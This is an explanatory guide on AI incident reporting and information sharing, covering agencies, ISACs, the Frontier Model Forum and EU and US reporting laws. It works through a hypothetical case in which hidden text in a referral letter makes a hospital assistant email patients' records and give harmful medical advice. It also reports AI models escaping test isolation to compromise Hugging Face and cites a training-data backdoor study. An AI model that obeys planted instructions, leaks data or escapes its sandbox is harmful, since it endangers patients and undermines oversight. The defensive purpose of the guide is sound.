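On 7 December 2026 the White House told regulators to look for ways to make voluntary reporting less risky. Agencies must immediately review their existing policies and take lawful steps to "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" with the government and within industry (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*).

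*President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the memorandum covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose. Agencies should propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can create, but companies remain responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report. The Korean news report *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026) says that the protection is also meant for individuals who report a weakness or incident to repair or prevent damage.

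So far this is mainly an instruction to prepare a "safe harbour", although news reports already call it one. A company that volunteers information now should assume that its legal protection has not changed, including whatever the 2015 Act provides while it remains in force. An agency can promise not to use a report in its own enforcement, which could be valuable, but it generally can't stop a patient from suing a hospital, for example. That would take an act of Congress. Operators should watch for the rules that individual agencies adopt over the next year, especially those from their own regulator.

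The memorandum could help AI operators in particular because their incidents often fall outside existing reporting duties. If an assistant obeys a hidden instruction but a mail filter stops the message, no personal data leaves the company and the law may not require a report. Other operators could still learn a lot from the attempt.

### Britain, Germany and Australia

Companies elsewhere have similar reporting channels, but the agencies differ in how separate they are from regulators. This matters to an operator that admits in its report that it gave an assistant too much power.

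| Agency | Channel | Confidentiality | Separation from regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, UK | Online reporting form | It belongs to the intelligence agency GCHQ, which freedom-of-information law doesn't cover | It doesn't pass a victim's information to the data protection regulator without consent |
| BSI, Germany | Online portal, which also accepts voluntary reports | A sender can remain anonymous | Weak: the BSI also supervises many companies' cybersecurity |
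| Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | Online portal and a telephone line open at all hours | A law limits how the ASD may use and pass on what a victim volunteers | Regulators generally can't use that information against the victim |

The British arrangement is based on a memorandum that the NCSC and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) signed in September 2023. The ICO also undertook to recognise companies that engage with the NCSC, possibly by reducing a fine. The Capita case suggests that engagement can help reduce a fine. The ICO first proposed £45 million and settled on £14 million, and it listed Capita's engagement with the NCSC and other regulators among the mitigating factors. It also considered Capita's security improvements and its support for the people affected, so outsiders cannot tell how much the contact with the NCSC reduced the fine.

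The hospital group's national cyber agency is Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). It helps victims and issues warnings, but since December 2025 it has also enforced the German law that implements the EU's main cybersecurity directive. Under the directive, a voluntary report must not impose duties on the sender that it wouldn't otherwise have had, but the BSI may still learn of a failure that it has the power to investigate. The group could avoid this by reporting anonymously, but it would lose most of the help because the BSI wouldn't know whom to contact.

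The group should still report voluntarily, because the theft of 4,000 patients' records will almost certainly require formal reports, and the authorities will learn of it from those. The group's lawyer should check that the voluntary and formal accounts agree. For a harmless attempt that the filter caught, the group could report anonymously with little loss.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the network of national response teams and publishes analysis and a vulnerability database. It doesn't normally handle a single hospital's emergency, so it is not a substitute for the BSI. If the same letter has reached clinics in Austria and France, the BSI can alert the national teams in those countries through the network.

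Australia has the firmest separation of the three because its separation is set by statute. Since late 2024, the law has restricted how information that a victim volunteers to the ASD, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, can be used. A regulator can still demand the same facts directly from the company, and the restriction has exceptions for criminal offences. An Australian hospital could therefore describe its mistakes to the ASD more freely than a German one could to the BSI, but it couldn't use the report to escape an investigation.

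### A first message before the facts are complete

Sharing is much less useful if the operator waits until it can complete the whole form. If the gang sent its letter to 30 hospitals on the same night, a vague warning the next morning could prevent more harm than a complete one days later. The first message should separate what staff have seen from what they suspect, and say what they don't know.

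When a company first reports an intrusion, it is usually too early to name the attacker. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during internal tests in July 2026 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent that reached some internal data and service credentials. A company in that position could report what the intruder accessed well before anyone knew whose agent it was or whether a person had intended the attack.

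The message should ask a question that the agency can answer, since "please advise" gives an analyst nothing to look up. It should also say what the agency may pass on. The group should phone if the attack is still going on, and should avoid sending the message from a mail system that the attacker might be reading. The referral letter can wait until the agency explains how to send it safely. Contacting the agency voluntarily doesn't replace the reports that the law requires or extend their deadlines.

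On the morning of 10 November, the hospital group could send the BSI the following message through its portal.

> **Possible theft of patient records through an AI assistant. TLP:AMBER+STRICT.** At 07:40 today we found that our patient-messaging assistant had sent about 40 emails containing patients' records to one outside address overnight. We confirmed this in the mail log. We suspect, but have not confirmed, that hidden text in an attached referral letter caused it. We do not know who sent the letter or whether other systems are affected. We turned off the assistant's email at 07:55 and are saving its logs. It uses a rented model, and we have asked the provider to preserve its records. Have you seen the receiving domain, given below, in other attacks? Do you know of other hospitals with the same problem? You may warn other hospitals about the suspected method now, but please do not name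 us or our provider. We will send an update by 16:00, even if we have learned nothing new. Until then, please call the duty manager on the 24-hour number below.

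## Sharing with other companies

The BSI decides whether and when to pass the hospital group's warning on to other hospitals. The group can also warn them itself. It could ring the few security managers it knows, or reach far more through an ISAC, whose staff collect and check members' reports and send them to the other members.

### How an ISAC works

Most ISACs are non-profits that serve one industry. Their rules differ, but staff usually check that an applicant works in that industry, because a gang that got in could read what the defenders know about it. The company then typically signs an agreement to keep other members' information confidential and follow the Traffic Light Protocol, pays a fee that often rises with its revenue, and names the employees who will have accounts.

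The hospital group could submit its record of the 9 November attack through the ISAC's website without giving its name. The ISAC's analysts would look for other details that could identify the sender, compare the record with earlier reports and write an alert. But this won't hide the group's identity once newspapers have reported the theft.

WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) is a typical short alert. It summarises the launch of Gold Eagle, the White House's name for the Treasury's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. An analyst's note explains what the launch means for water companies and how members can apply to take part. The alert also lists the numbers of the standing intelligence questions it relates to, so members can skip alerts on questions they don't follow. Many ISACs also send indicators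 in STIX for members whose software can load them.

Analysts are also there to keep out noise. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported on a panel where Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality ISAC worried that members would lose trust if automated sharing lowered the quality of alerts. She also feared that AI analysis would break the "chain of custody", leaving members unsure where information came from. Health-ISAC is looking into using AI to send alerts faster and compile its daily reports. A prospective member can ask whether a person reads each alert before it goes out.

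### Why members take more than they give

Suppose 100 hospitals belong to an ISAC and each sees one new attack a year. A usable warning costs its sender €2,000 in staff and lawyers' time, and saves every other member €500 on average. If everyone shares, each hospital receives 99 warnings worth €49,500 and spends €2,000, a net gain of €47,500. A hospital that stays silent while the others share gains the full €49,500. Each hospital is €2,000 better off staying silent whatever the others do, but if they all stay silent, nobody gains anything. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn reached much the same conclusion with an economic model in 2003, finding that without some incentive to share, each company tries to free-ride on the others' efforts.

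Real members share more than this predicts, partly because senders get something back. An analyst may add facts to a sender's report, and other members may help the sender later. Denise Anderson, who heads Health-ISAC, told the same panel about a small Midwestern bank that Iran-linked hackers knocked offline in 2012 because it had the same name as a large one. Members of FS-ISAC, the financial sector's centre, sent staff to help it restart.

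An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) can make sharing more worthwhile for its members. It can reduce the cost of sending a warning, for example by accepting three lines and a log file and having its own analysts write the rest. If that cuts the cost to €200, one useful reply may be worth as much. An ISAC can also tie access to contributions, but a strict quota encourages low-quality submissions. For example, a member that owes ten indicators a month can copy ten hashes from a free feed.

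Naming the companies that share also seems to encourage sharing. Anderson recalled that in FS-ISAC's early days, banks didn't want their names on what they shared, which discouraged others from sharing. The centre made sharing easier, and members shared more once they saw who was doing it. This is a recollection, and sharing became easier at the same time as names became visible, so it can't show how much the names contributed. A sensible compromise is to allow anonymity when members report their own breaches but encourage names on everything else.

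Legal risk also discourages companies from sharing, though the lapses of the 2015 Act suggest that it matters less among people who already know each other. During the first lapse, Nick Andersen of CISA described the agency's work with industry as "relationship-based", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says*.

Members who only read aren't necessarily a burden. A small clinic that blocks a malicious domain takes nothing from the hospital that reported it, and Lindemoen thinks large companies almost have a duty to help smaller teams. The main drawback of a large, silent membership is that more people can leak an alert, which makes the active members more careful about what they write.

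*Helping hands* examines large-scale sharing by a volunteer community that listed malicious domains during the pandemic. The community had more than 4,000 members, but its list mostly repeated what industry sources already had. Submitted domains often failed an automatic check that required existing scanners to recognise them as malicious. The check kept false alarms low but also filtered out much of what was new. The community added most on COVID-19 domains, but these made up only a few per cent of the list.

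The study measured the list, not the attacks that members avoided, so it can't show how much membership is worth. But its lesson about checks applies directly to AI. No antivirus scanner would have flagged the referral letter of 9 November, so an ISAC that sends alerts only after a scanner flags something would have discarded the hospital group's report. Somebody who understands AI assistants has to read such reports.

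### Where a company can share an attack on an AI system

Four kinds of group are open to at least some companies.

| Group | Who may join | What members exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Sector ISAC, such as Health-ISAC | Organisations in the industry | Attacks of all kinds on that industry |
| IT-ISAC | Companies in information technology | Attacks of all kinds, with separate forums for AI threats |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Anyone may submit; MITRE then considers the sender's organisation as a recipient | Anonymised accounts of attacks on AI systems and accidents involving them |
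| Frontier Model Forum agreement | The Forum's member companies | Weaknesses in advanced models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities |

A sector ISAC is the natural choice for the hospital group, because the gang behind the letter is more likely to target another hospital next than a software company. Health-ISAC accepts members outside the United States. Outsiders can't easily judge how much a sector ISAC knows about AI assistants, because most alerts go only to members.

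The IT-ISAC says in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that it often shares intelligence on AI threats and that its technical committee and special interest groups frequently discuss them. It gives no figures and writes mainly about attackers who use AI, so an operator should ask how many of these discussions concerned attacks on AI systems.

MITRE's scheme is the most open. MITRE (2024) launched it in October 2024 after working with more than 15 companies, including the American hospital operator HCA Healthcare, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft. Companies have to submit an incident to be considered for the group that receives incidents from others, which gives them a reason to contribute. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) lists faster incident sharing among the programme's plans for 2025. Neither the launch notice nor the plans include the number of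 incidents submitted so far, so a company can't tell how much it would receive in return.

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the most closed. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to testimony by the Forum's director, Meserole (2026). They signed in March 2025, and the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says it had spent the past year working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what they would share. The agreement covers weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks and poisoned data as examples of weaknesses. Threats include the people and methods behind attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Dangerous capabilities include a model's ability to help make biological weapons, so this category isn't about attacks on AI.

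The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A web commentary titled *Frontier Model Forum* cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also sharing ways to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. These accounts are decent evidence that rivals exchange sensitive material through the Forum, though the first is the Forum's description of its own work. They provide little evidence about whether the exchange has stopped any attacks.

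The hospital group can't join the Forum, but its model provider may be a member. If so, the group can send the provider the cleaned version of the letter and ask it to tell the other developers. A hospital that rents its model from a company outside the Forum, such as the French developer Mistral, can't do this.

### The government's AI-ISAC and its private namesake

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, together with the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and the White House cyber office. The AI-ISAC would share information about threats to AI security "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry.

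On 3 February 2026 Andersen told reporters that a memorandum with several options was moving through the government and that he had no timetable. He called it "pre-decisional", according to Nextgov/FCW. The government was still weighing how much of the leadership should come from industry. Andersen didn't want a government body that ran parallel to companies' own efforts, according to CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel*. No launch had become public by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan.

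Gold Eagle did launch, in July 2026, but it handles reports of software vulnerabilities and is not a substitute. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), a fact sheet CISA published in August recast it as a "triage and deduplication layer" for those reports. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that companies should keep reporting active incidents through the existing channels.

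A private organisation called AI-ISAC already exists. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced it on 22 October 2025, three months after the Action Plan. The International Association of Certified ISAOs hosts it. ISAOs are information sharing and analysis organisations, which resemble ISACs but can form around any shared interest.

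People might easily confuse the two, because the private body has an address at NASA's Kennedy Space Center and both speakers at its launch webinar had worked for the Department of Homeland Security. Joining it would not give an operator a place in the government's centre, which did not yet exist when Andersen described it the following February. The private body promises round-the-clock intelligence and response tools, but its announcement names no member companies. It may turn out to be useful, and an operator can judge it like any other group, by asking who belongs and what they have shared.

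### Whether AI needs a centre of its own

The IT-ISAC thinks the government should drop the idea of a separate ISAC for AI and use the existing centres. It argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that phishing has no ISAC of its own. It says sector ISACs know how a threat will affect their members, already exchange information through the National Council of ISACs, and have trusted ways of receiving sensitive intelligence from the government, so officials can already pass on what they know about AI threats.

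Much of this is right, and it fits the hospital group's case well. But the argument is about attackers using AI, and they can also attack AI systems. Hospitals, banks and shops all depend on models from a few developers, whereas phishing has no supply chain. The IT-ISAC also has an interest in the answer, since a new centre could compete with it for members and attention.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose a centre that includes the model developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, along with the largest data centre operators and agencies such as the NSA, FBI and CISA. Companies would report incidents and new attack methods. The agencies would tell them which states are behind particular attacks, which unpatched flaws threaten their systems and which operations are under way.

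Poisoned training data is the best example of why AI developers might share threat intelligence with each other. In an experiment by Anthropic researchers, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. If one developer found 250 such pages on the public web, others might already have collected the same pages for training, and a list of addresses would let them check. The list would be of no use to an organisation that doesn't train models, such as a hospital.

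Developers can already exchange it through the Forum, so the gap is narrower than it looks. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the Forum's agreement lacks government participation and legal protection. They want the Department of Homeland Security to create a safe harbour for sharing information about attacks on models, but a department can't by itself grant the antitrust protection that the 2015 Act gives for indicators. They also read the Action Plan as leaving developers out of the AI-ISAC. The wording allows that, but Cybersecurity Dive expected the centre to help AI companies exchange information about threats, so the administration may already have moved towards their position.

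In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for a fusion centre where government and companies would combine what they know, including secret intelligence. Her main example is the dispute in which the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on 12 June 2026. Anthropic restored them on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. In Hersman's view, the two sides had no shared facts to work from and made up the rules as they went along. She lists related proposals from three think tanks, one of which wants a "federal fusion point for AI risk information".

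Her argument is strongest for misuse of models in biology, where she says there is no established channel between government and industry. She grants that the structures for sharing unclassified information about cyber attacks are more developed. A fusion centre would therefore mostly address a different problem from the hospital group's. It could still help a developer that foreign spies are trying to steal from, because the agencies may know about the spies from secret sources. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted also wanted the government to share classified threat intelligence with AI companies.

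Trust is the main obstacle. A developer might hesitate to describe its weaknesses to a government that has just taken its products off the market. Even Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said that once the government enters the field directly, it tends to want to "adjust the dials", which is hard to reverse. He was arguing against regulation (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*), but a company deciding what to tell a fusion centre could have the same worry.

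The proposals look quite different when applied to particular attacks.

| Attack | Existing ISACs | Centre for developers | Fusion centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters with hidden instructions reach 30 hospitals | Good fit: the health ISAC can warn them all | Developers might spot the pattern but have to warn hospitals separately | Little to add, since nothing here is secret |
| Poisoned web pages enter several developers' training data | Weak fit, unless the developers are members | Good fit | Useful if a state is responsible |
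| Spies try to steal a developer's model | Limited by secrecy | Good fit if agencies take part | Good fit |
| A malicious add-on steals an advertising agency's model key | No help if the agency can't join | Indirect help through its provider | No help |

An advertising agency would gain little from any of them. It belongs to none of the 16 sectors that the US government treats as critical infrastructure, and it isn't an AI company either. The think tank Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to make AI another critical sector, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) explains that this status brings free help with incidents and tailored, real-time threat intelligence. But the agency would not qualify, because the think tank's definition covers organisations "whose primary purpose" is to build or run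 AI systems. A former Homeland Security official also expects departments to fight over which of them would lead the sector.

For now such a company can submit incidents to MITRE's scheme, read its provider's notices and ask its trade association whether members exchange warnings. In Germany it can also join the BSI's Alliance for Cyber Security, which is free and open to companies outside critical sectors.

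The case for a new centre is therefore reasonable for developers but weak for most operators. Operators would benefit more if developers shared what they learn about attacks on customers with the existing ISACs. At least one ISAC already works with a developer. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and the ISAC for American state and local governments, though it covers using AI to defend networks, not attacks on AI systems.

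### Choosing a group and judging it after a year

The hospital group should join at most two sharing schemes, because somebody has to read what they send. One should be made up of its peers, such as Health-ISAC, and the other should cover AI, such as MITRE's scheme.

Before paying, the group can ask Health-ISAC how many members run an assistant that reads patients' records, and ask to see three past alerts about attacks on AI systems. If Health-ISAC has no such alerts, the group might still join to protect its other systems, but it shouldn't count the fee as spending on the assistant's safety. The group also needs to know whether regulators, police or vendors can read members' reports, and whether it may forward alerts to its model provider.

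One named employee should then check the alerts against the group's five questions and keep a simple log of those that told the group something it hadn't already learned for free, noting any decision that changed as a result. The group should also send the ISAC one useful report a quarter and ask the members one question, such as whether anyone has managed, without annoying doctors, to stop an assistant from emailing new addresses. The replies will show sooner than the alerts whether any members have the same problems.

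Suppose a company pays a €12,000 membership fee, and over a year its staff spend two hours a week reading for 46 weeks and eight hours on each of four reports. That is 124 hours, or €7,440 at €60 an hour, which brings the total cost of membership to €19,440. If membership changed three decisions, each cost €6,480. That is good value for a rule that stops the next theft of records, but poor value for a slightly earlier software update.

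As in the trial of a feed, three results are too few to predict the next year, so it is better to decide in advance what would justify leaving. The hospital group could leave if no decision changed and fewer than two of its four questions got a useful answer. It should first check whether it had sent anything worth answering.

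## Making the reports that the law requires

Besides the warnings it chooses to send, the hospital group must make some reports by law. Most of these duties depend on an effect, such as a leak of personal data, an interrupted service or an injury, and hardly any arise because somebody attacked an AI system. The group must report the theft of 9 November because criminals obtained 4,000 patients' records, and it would have had the same duty if a burglar had stolen paper copies. Other duties depend on an organisation's role, and fall on companies that sell software or train very large models.

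An operator therefore doesn't need to know the cause before it reports. If the assistant sends a patient's record to a stranger, that is a breach under data protection law whatever the cause. Even a clever prompt injection usually doesn't need to be reported if a filter stopped it.

### Finding the duties that apply

Five questions find most of the duties.

1. Did personal data leak, change or become unavailable? If so, data protection law probably applies.
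2. Does the organisation provide a service that the law treats as essential, such as healthcare, electricity or banking? If so, it should check whether the incident was serious enough for the sector's cybersecurity rules.
3. Did anyone suffer an injury? Rules on medical devices and other products may then apply.
4. Does the organisation sell the affected software, or did it train the affected model? Manufacturers and model developers have duties of their own.
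5. Does a contract require a notice, for example to customers or an insurer?

The operator should repeat the questions for each country where it operates or where the affected people live. It should record when a staff member first had good reason to answer yes, because most deadlines run from then.

A shop whose chatbot is tricked into promising someone a discount can probably answer no to all five questions. The hospital group answers yes to the first two. It doesn't sell the assistant and didn't train the model.

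### Duties and deadlines in December 2026

The table gives the main duties under each law. Deadlines run from when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, unless otherwise stated.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including hospitals | Severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to other people | Early warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 hours; final report a month after the notification | National authority or response team; the BSI in Germany | Yes, through national laws |
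| GDPR | Whoever decides why and how to use the data | Breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours where feasible; affected people "without undue delay" if the risk is high | Data protection authority; affected people | Yes |
| DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Major computer incident | 4 hours after classing it as major, and within 24 hours of awareness; update 72 hours after the first report; final report a month after the update | Financial supervisor | Yes |
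| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 and 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix exists, or a month after the 72-hour report of an incident | National response team and ENISA | Yes, since 11 September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 to 15 days | Market surveillance authority | Not in practice |
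| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incident | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office | Yes |
| HIPAA, the US health privacy law | Hospitals, health insurers and their contractors | Breach of unsecured health data | 60 days at most; smaller breaches go to the government once a year | Patients; health department; sometimes the media | Yes |
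| CIRCIA, the US critical-infrastructure reporting law | Organisations that the final rule will define | Substantial cyber incident; ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying | CISA | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State emergency office; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Yes |
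| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the state's financial regulator | From 1 January 2027 |
| UK GDPR | As for the GDPR | As for the GDPR | 72 hours where feasible | ICO; affected people | Yes |
| UK NIS Regulations 2018 | Operators of essential services and some digital firms | Serious effect on the continuity of the service | 72 hours | Sector regulator | Yes |

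A bank reports under DORA instead of NIS2, so it doesn't have to send both.

Sources disagree about when Article 73 of the AI Act starts to apply. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a popular reference site, gives 2 August 2026. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products already covered by EU safety rules. According to National Law Review, these products include medical devices.

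Both answers have a basis in the text. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and postponed the sections that define which systems are high-risk and what their providers and operators must do. Article 73 is in another chapter, and the amended timetable, reprinted in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, doesn't list it as postponed, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and no rule defining those systems is in force yet. The Latvian dates are the better guide, although a court could disagree. Companies can already prepare with the draft guidance and reporting template in the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025).

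The postponement doesn't help the biggest model developers. Article 55 has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which broadly means the largest ones, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. The article sets no fixed number of days for reporting, but developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have promised a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and within five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights.

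The Cyber Resilience Act covers only some AI companies. A company that sells an AI agent for people to install on their computers is a manufacturer under the act, but a hospital that builds an assistant only for its own use is not. A model that customers can reach only over the internet is generally a service and falls outside the act, unless it is an essential part of a product that someone sells.

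In the United States, Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but companies still have no duty under it because CISA hasn't finished the rule that would put it into effect. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025, then moved its target to May 2026 and again to September. The rule reached the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. At that time, only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA. The final rule may well differ from the 2024 proposal. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, see possible clues to the changes in CISA's June meetings with industry.

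The laws in California and New York apply to companies that develop the most advanced models, so ordinary operators don't have to report anything under either. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries that result from someone stealing or altering a model's weights or from the developer losing control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe markedly more likely. A developer whose weights were stolen would not have to report the theft unless somebody was hurt as a result. The same theft would fall under the five-day reporting promise in the EU's code of practice.

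Under Britain's 2018 rules, whether an operator must report an incident depends mainly on whether the service kept running. A British hospital hit by the attack of 9 November would have had to tell the ICO about the records, but might not have had to tell its health regulator, since patients could still get treatment. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would also cover incidents that compromise data. It would require a first notice within 24 hours and a full one within 72, with copies to the NCSC, and would extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. Most of the new duties would start only when ministers make further regulations, so a British operator should plan around the 2018 deadlines until then.

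### The hospital group's first 72 hours

The group's time limit for reporting the breach started at 07:40 on Tuesday, 10 November, when the mail administrator saw that patients' records had gone to an outside address. European data protection authorities treat an organisation as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised. The log was enough evidence of that, even though nobody yet knew about the hidden text.

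The group must judge for itself whether the theft counts as significant under NIS2. The assistant's failure did not interrupt any treatment, but a criminal now has the records of 4,000 people waiting to see a cardiologist, and could blackmail them or send them convincing fake bills. That is considerable damage on any sensible reading. If the group were unsure, it would be better to report, because the early warning is short and the BSI can close the case.

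| Time since discovery | What the group knows | What it does or sends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours (Tuesday 07:40) | About 40 emails containing records went to one outside address | Starts a written log of times and decisions |
| 15 minutes | The assistant can still send email | Switches its email off and asks the model provider to preserve its records |
| About 1 hour | It suspects the referral letter | Sends the BSI its voluntary warning |
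| 8 hours (Tuesday 16:00) | The letter contains a hidden instruction | Files the NIS2 early warning, saying that it suspects a crime and knows of no effects abroad |
| 24 hours (Wednesday 07:40) | It is still counting patients | Nothing further; this was the limit for the early warning |
| 32 hours (Wednesday 16:00) | The emails held 4,000 patients' records | Decides that the risk to patients is high and drafts a letter to them |
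| 55 hours (Thursday 15:00) | The letter almost certainly caused the emails; the sender is unknown | Notifies the data protection authority, sends the BSI its 72-hour notification, and begins informing patients |
| 72 hours (Friday 07:40) | Nothing new | Nothing further; this was the limit for both notices |
| One month after the notification (Saturday 12 December) | The cause and the repairs | Has sent the BSI its final report the day before |

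The group could send the voluntary warning and the early warning as one message, but it should check that the BSI treats the message as both. The group has to state in the early warning whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident might affect other countries.

At 55 hours the group still doesn't know who attacked it, but it doesn't need to know that to report the breach. The GDPR requires the kind of breach, the approximate numbers of people and records, the likely consequences, the measures taken and a person to contact, and it allows an organisation to supply this information in stages. The group can write "about 4,000" and correct it later. An incomplete notice on Thursday is better than a full one the following week, since the group would have to explain the delay and can be fined for it.

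The group should write to patients as soon as it has a reliable list of their names, without waiting for the authority's reply. The letter must be in plain language. Most patients would not understand "An unauthorised disclosure occurred via an automated agent". The group could write that criminals have copied details of their heart condition and may pretend to be the hospital, and give a telephone number for checking whether a message is genuine.

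The 72 hours include weekends. If the administrator had found the emails at 07:40 on a Friday, both notices would have been due by 07:40 on Monday. The group's lawyer and data protection officer therefore need deputies who can work on a Sunday.

The formal reports also have to agree with each other. Under NIS2, the BSI must inform the data protection authority if it finds a security failure that may involve a reportable breach, so the two authorities may compare the reports they received. If the group tells one that the assistant "malfunctioned" and the other that a criminal manipulated it, it will have to explain the difference. Being candid with the data protection authority is less risky than it may seem, because German law generally bars using a breach notice to fine its sender unless the sender consents.

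### What to tell the model provider

No EU law now in force requires the group to report the attack to the company whose model it rents. The AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to inform the provider immediately after a serious incident, but this duty has been postponed. The group itself would be the provider of the assistant, because its developers built it, while the company that supplies the model would be the provider of a general-purpose model. If the assistant were high-risk and Article 73 applied, the group itself would have to report the incident.

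The contract may require more than the law does, such as prompt notice of a stolen key or misuse of the account. Even without such a clause, the group needs the provider's help before Thursday. When it asks the provider on Tuesday morning to preserve records, it should give the account number and the hours of the attack. By Wednesday it can add the request numbers and the cleaned version of the letter, and ask whether the same text has reached other customers.

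The provider also needs to know how much harm the attack did, so that it can decide whether it must file its own report with the AI Office. Breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights count as serious incidents, and data protection is one of those rights, so a theft of health records through the model might qualify. The link to the model is weak if the assistant merely had too many permissions, but much stronger if the same hidden passage works on hundreds of other customers, which only the provider can find out.

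A model provider that handles patients' data on the group's behalf is normally a processor under the GDPR, and must tell the group without undue delay about any breach of that data it discovers. If the provider had noticed the theft first, the group's 72 hours would normally have begun when the provider told the group. Their contract must also require the provider to help the group with its notices.

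### If a patient is harmed

Suppose the hidden passage had also told the assistant to email the patients on the list and tell them to stop taking their blood thinners before their appointments. One patient does so and has a stroke on Friday. The hospital learns of the connection on Monday, 16 November.

The group's first duty is medical. That same day, its staff have to telephone everyone who received the false advice, because a letter would arrive too late. The group then adds the injury to its reports to the BSI and the data protection authority.

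It may also have to report to Germany's medical devices authority, BfArM, depending on what the assistant is for. Software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. An assistant that sorts patients' symptoms by urgency probably is one, but an assistant meant to pass on messages and arrange appointments probably isn't, even though it gave medical advice that night. German rules require people who use medical devices professionally to report a suspected serious incident immediately. EU law gives manufacturers up to 15 days, or 10 if the patient dies or her health unexpectedly gets seriously worse, and two for a serious threat to public health.

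As a result, the authority with the most experience of investigating such injuries might hear of only one of the two cases, even though the stroke is equally serious in both. If the group is unsure how to classify its assistant, it should ask BfArM, preferably before an incident occurs.

The AI Act will narrow the gap later. The law firm Jones Walker (2025) describes reporting deadlines under Article 73 of two to 15 days, depending on severity, with ten days for a death. From 2 December 2027, these could apply to an assistant that decides which emergency patients doctors see first. For medical devices, the act as adopted in 2024 leaves the reporting of injuries to the device rules, so hospitals should not have to report the same injury twice.

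The model provider also has a stronger reason to report to the AI Office than it had for the theft alone, because serious harm to a person's health is plainly a serious incident under the AI Act. If the provider is a Californian developer, it probably doesn't have to report under SB 53. Nobody stole or altered the model's weights, and one assistant obeying a false instruction is a doubtful example of a developer losing control of its model.

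These answers would be much the same if there had been no attacker and the model had invented the advice. NIS2 might not apply, depending on how the BSI viewed a malfunction, but the rules on injuries would still apply in the same way.

### Several reports about one attack

The hospital group must report the same theft to two authorities within the same 72 hours. Some American companies could have far more reports to make. *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), published in July by GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, found 117 federal regulations from 37 agencies that set cybersecurity requirements for private organisations. Of these, 48 regulations from 27 agencies required incident reports. The numbers vary considerably between sectors.

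| Sector | Regulations | Regulations requiring incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Financial services | 19 | 15 |
| Transport | 22 | 11 |
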